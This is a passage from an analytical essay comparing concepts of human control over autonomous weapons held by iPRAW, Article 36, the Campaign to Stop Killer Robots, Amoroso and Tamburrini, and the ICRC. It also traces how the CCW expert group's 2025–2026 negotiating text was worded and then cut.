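The GGE has moved towards a standard that varies with context. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a background paper by the chair on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group's final report of September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch also criticised Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

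UNIDIR's scenarios may help states work out the details. Persi Paoli and his colleagues wrote them for land, sea and air, and for both civil wars and wars between states. Governments can use them to test their doctrine, rules of engagement and weapon reviews, and the user guide explains how to work with operational variables during an exercise. The compendium of scenarios deliberately contains no legal conclusions, so it can't supply the missing minimum. UNIDIR's earlier research found that many disagreements about autonomous weapons come from older disagreements about IHL, but that states were very interested in concrete measures for compliance. Two armies might therefore agree to keep a counterattacking weapon in an uninhabited valley without agreeing on why the law requires it.

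## How the concept compares with meaningful human control and the ICRC's position

iPRAW joined an argument about human control that others had started. Article 36 had circulated papers on "meaningful human control" since 2013, four years before the panel's first meeting, and the phrase became the central demand of the campaign against autonomous weapons. The ICRC reached a similar position by way of the law of war. It is easy to exaggerate the differences. iPRAW itself used the phrase "meaningful human control" once in its 2019 statement to the GGE.

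### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36, starts from two premises. The first is that hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. The word "meaningful" excludes this second case, but Roff and Moyes used it mainly to signal that states still had to define the idea together.

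Article 36 proposed four elements of meaningful human control that year. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the place where it will operate. Someone must judge and act in time, and be able to intervene. People must also be accountable to a certain standard.

The first three elements fit easily into iPRAW's scheme. Predictable and transparent technology is a matter of design, and the next two closely resemble situational understanding and intervention. Accountability fits less well, because it comes after the attack. Roff and Moyes divided control into what happens before, during and after the use of force, while iPRAW treated accountability as a reason to demand control rather than a part of it. Roff and Moyes were also less strict about intervention than iPRAW, which counts only human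 action. Where a weapon works faster than people can, they accepted timely intervention by "another system, process, or human", so a second computer could stop the first.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) divides control into decision-making components, such as time to deliberate; technological components, such as reliability; and operational components, such as limits on area and duration. It proposes a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, bans on weapons that are unacceptable by nature, and detailed duties for the use of all other weapons that select and engage targets. The Campaign suggested that the bans could cover weapons that target people, even if they operate under meaningful human control. Such weapons would identify their victims from data such as weight, heat or sound, and the Campaign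 considered this an offence against human dignity.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a 2019 paper for ICRAC, asked what control is for. They gave it three functions. It must stop a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack, make it possible to hold somebody responsible, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. To decide how much control this requires, they adapted a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

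1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Their default is level 1 or 2, and states would have to agree internationally on every exception. Level 3 could be enough for targets planners have chosen in advance, or in places without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas. Level 4 could be enough for purely defensive weapons such as the Phalanx. They consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control, unless the limits on time and space are so tight that each targeting decision can still be traced to a person.

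If a commander fires a salvo of British Brimstone missiles at a particular column of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level 1, because she chose the column. If she sends the missiles to search a "kill box" for whatever tanks are there, the attack falls outside level 1, because the missiles select the targets. An early version of Brimstone could only work autonomously. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that lets a person pick the target with a laser.

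The scale is stricter than iPRAW's concept. Both of the imaginary drone posts described earlier operate at level 3, on a road with civilian traffic. Amoroso and Tamburrini would rule out both, regardless of how good the screens were or how rested the operators were. iPRAW would first assess what each operator could understand and stop. This lets it distinguish a post with adequate human control from one without it, but also gives a commander more room to argue that her post's control is adequate.

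### What the ICRC asks for

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) gives three conditions for supervising an autonomous system: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so. These match iPRAW's two requirements, except that the ICRC lists time separately. The ICRC called supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate "absolute minimum requirements", but added that even these would not solve every problem. Supervisors tend to trust the machine too much, lose track of what is happening, or feel less responsible because a machine stands between them and the act.

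The same paper helps explain an apparent disagreement about predictability. iPRAW held that limits on time and space do not make a weapon more predictable, whereas the ICRC thought that such limits could make the consequences of using it more predictable. Both can be right, because the ICRC separates knowing how a system works from knowing what will result, and tight limits improve only the second.

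In 2020 the ICRC published a joint report with SIPRI. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set out three types of control:

- controls on the weapon's parameters of use, such as the type of target, the duration and a way to deactivate it
- controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out
- controls through human-machine interaction, such as supervision

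The second type adds to iPRAW's account, which mostly treats the surroundings as a circumstance that determines how much control is necessary. In the joint report, changing the surroundings is itself a form of control, as when a commander puts up a fence.

The report also cites iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control*. Anja Dahlmann of iPRAW attended the June 2019 workshop behind the report, as did Asaro and Moyes. These groups were plainly working on the problem together, though these links don't show who persuaded whom.

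The main change in the ICRC's position came in May 2021, when it called for new binding rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In its legal paper, first published in October 2025 and updated in 2026, it calls for a ban on weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and on weapons that target people directly. It wants all others to be limited in targets, duration, area and scale, used only where no civilians are present, and effectively supervised. It compares this with how states treated landmines, first restricting them and later banning anti-personnel mines. The comparison is close because a mine selects and engages its victim without human intervention and so meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

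The ICRC's case against weapons that target people rests on more than ethics, which the legal paper leaves aside. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces might adopt them and armed groups might acquire them. The ICRC wanted to limit attacks on objects to those that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

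### Where they really disagree

| | iPRAW | Article 36 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Amoroso and Tamburrini | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose of the text** | Help the GGE describe minimum requirements | Get states to define the necessary control | Outline a treaty | Give the phrase content and outline a treaty | Clarify existing law and argue for new rules |
| **What people control** | Selection and engagement of targets | Individual attacks | The use of force, including by police | Selection and engagement of targets | The weapon's task, its surroundings and its operation |
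| **Stage of the weapon's life** | Design and use | Before, during and after use | Development, production and use | Training, design and use | Development and use |
| **Role of context** | Determines how much control is necessary | Something the user must understand | Something a treaty can limit | Can justify agreed exceptions | Something users must limit strictly |
| **Ethical basis** | Human responsibility for killing | Moral concerns alongside legal ones | Human dignity | Civilian protection, responsibility and dignity | Concern about machines deciding on life and death |
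| **Rule proposed** | Minimum human control by design and in use | Human control over each attack | A general duty, bans and detailed duties | A person chooses the target unless states agree otherwise | Two bans, and limits on all other autonomous weapons |

Much of this is a difference of emphasis. All five call for people to understand what the weapon is doing and be able to act on what they know, and all allow for context. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit iPRAW with coining "control by design", and their proposed treaty has separate sections on "control by design" and "control in use". They also quote Brazil, which told the GGE in 2019 that both concepts could be useful but that most legal duties arise in use, above all in the decision to engage.

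The sharpest disagreement is over autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC would ban them even with good human supervision, but iPRAW's two requirements include no such ban. A weapon meets iPRAW's standard, whether it targets a radar or a sentry, if its operator understands the situation well enough and can stop the attack. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objects on grounds of dignity, which would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

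The definitions also affect what a treaty restricting "autonomous weapons" would cover. It would include a supervised Phalanx gun under the ICRC's functional definition but might not under iPRAW's, even if someone aimed the gun at a crowded harbour and called the human control sufficient.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a state to persuade others before it relaxes control, whereas iPRAW left more of that judgment to the people who plan and carry out an operation. Their judgment may be better informed, but they also have the strongest reason to find the control adequate.

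### Judgement, command or control?

The United States rejects "control" as the standard. It prefers the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that its directive on autonomy in weapons requires, and in 2018 it told the GGE that no fixed level suits every context. There is a reason for this preference beyond avoiding obligations, since judgment and control don't always occur together. A soldier may think hard before firing a bullet she can't recall, while someone who presses a button without thinking has plenty of control but uses no judgment. If the aim is a considered decision, the standard may as well require that directly.

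The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots replied that "control" is common in international law and is both stronger and broader than "judgment". It also preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate", because "meaningful" requires substance while "appropriate" depends more on the context. The argument for "control" is the stronger of the two. A commander who judges an attack carefully and then sees a bus drive up to the target needs some way to stop the missile, and a standard that requires only judgement does not guarantee her one. The argument for "meaningful" is weaker, since that word also leaves a great deal to whoever applies it. iPRAW's concept avoids some of this dispute because it includes both situational understanding, which provides the basis for judgement, and intervention, which lets people act on it.

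The American standard may be changing. Tan (2026) reports in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and that the government had not published one by late September.

A proposal from 2026 would replace control with "meaningful human command". The word appeals to armed forces because a commander already sets the aim and the limits, delegates the rest to her soldiers and answers for the result. But soldiers can see a white flag and hold their fire, and each of them has legal duties of his own. A weapon has no such duties. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that states were discussing at the time, places legal obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A commander who delegates to a weapon instead of a soldier therefore loses a second person who could refuse to fire.

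Amoroso and Tamburrini had already made a related objection to a Dutch proposal that placed human control in the planning of an attack. They thought this might work for a bunker located beforehand, but not for targets that appear during the mission, least of all among civilians.

### The wording states took up

In his rolling text of December 2025, the GGE's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this text, states should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, limit its targets, duration, area and number of engagements, prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement, and make sure that it can be deactivated in time. They should also provide understandable interfaces and train the people who use them. These measures include both control by design and control in use, though the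 text uses neither term and no document shows that iPRAW was the source.

Delegates could support the phrase partly because they interpreted it differently. They were still debating its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) urged states to keep everything in the text that helped ensure "meaningful human control". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that had backed the elements as a basis for negotiations by the morning of 4 September 2026, the last day of the talks. Those states had endorsed versions that circulated before the final cuts.

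The wording had begun to shift earlier that week. In Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty asked states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the UN's automatic transcripts, the Turkish delegate on the last day and the chair a week later both speak of "control and human judgment". If the adopted text uses that order, "human" modifies only "judgment", and a state could argue that software may exercise control.

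Another change bears on iPRAW's distinction between control by design and control in use. The December text required states to ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's capabilities and limits. On 3 September the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised draft required only that it be possible, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). This is a reasonable requirement for engineers, but it is weaker for armies, which could buy an intelligible weapon and give it to someone who hasn't learned how it works.

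The heaviest cuts came at the end. Tan, citing a Washington Post report, writes that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. The two countries reportedly secured the removal of requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that users take ethics into account. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) highlights the removal of another requirement, that people review targets selected by AI. According to Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), the rewriting took place in the final 15 hours.

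These three accounts share one origin, and the Post relied on three unnamed people as well as documents. But Human Rights Watch had already found, on 7 September, that the final report did not fully reflect the progress states had made. The transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that Austria complained that same week that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The reported cuts affected both control by design, since predictability and reliability depend largely on engineers, and control in use, which clearly includes reviewing a target before a strike.

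The group did agree that the definition excludes attacks on a specific group of targets that people have chosen. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that this exclusion covers a particular formation that the planners have identified, but not a category of objects from which the weapon picks its own targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini made the same distinction between the column of tanks and the kill box.

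The requirement of human control remained, but states agreed on little about what it demands. Turkey put on record that the requirement creates no new legal standard and does not call for constant direct control. Russia called human control important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. Under that approach, two armies could both claim to have kept human control even if one checked every target before a strike and the other checked none.
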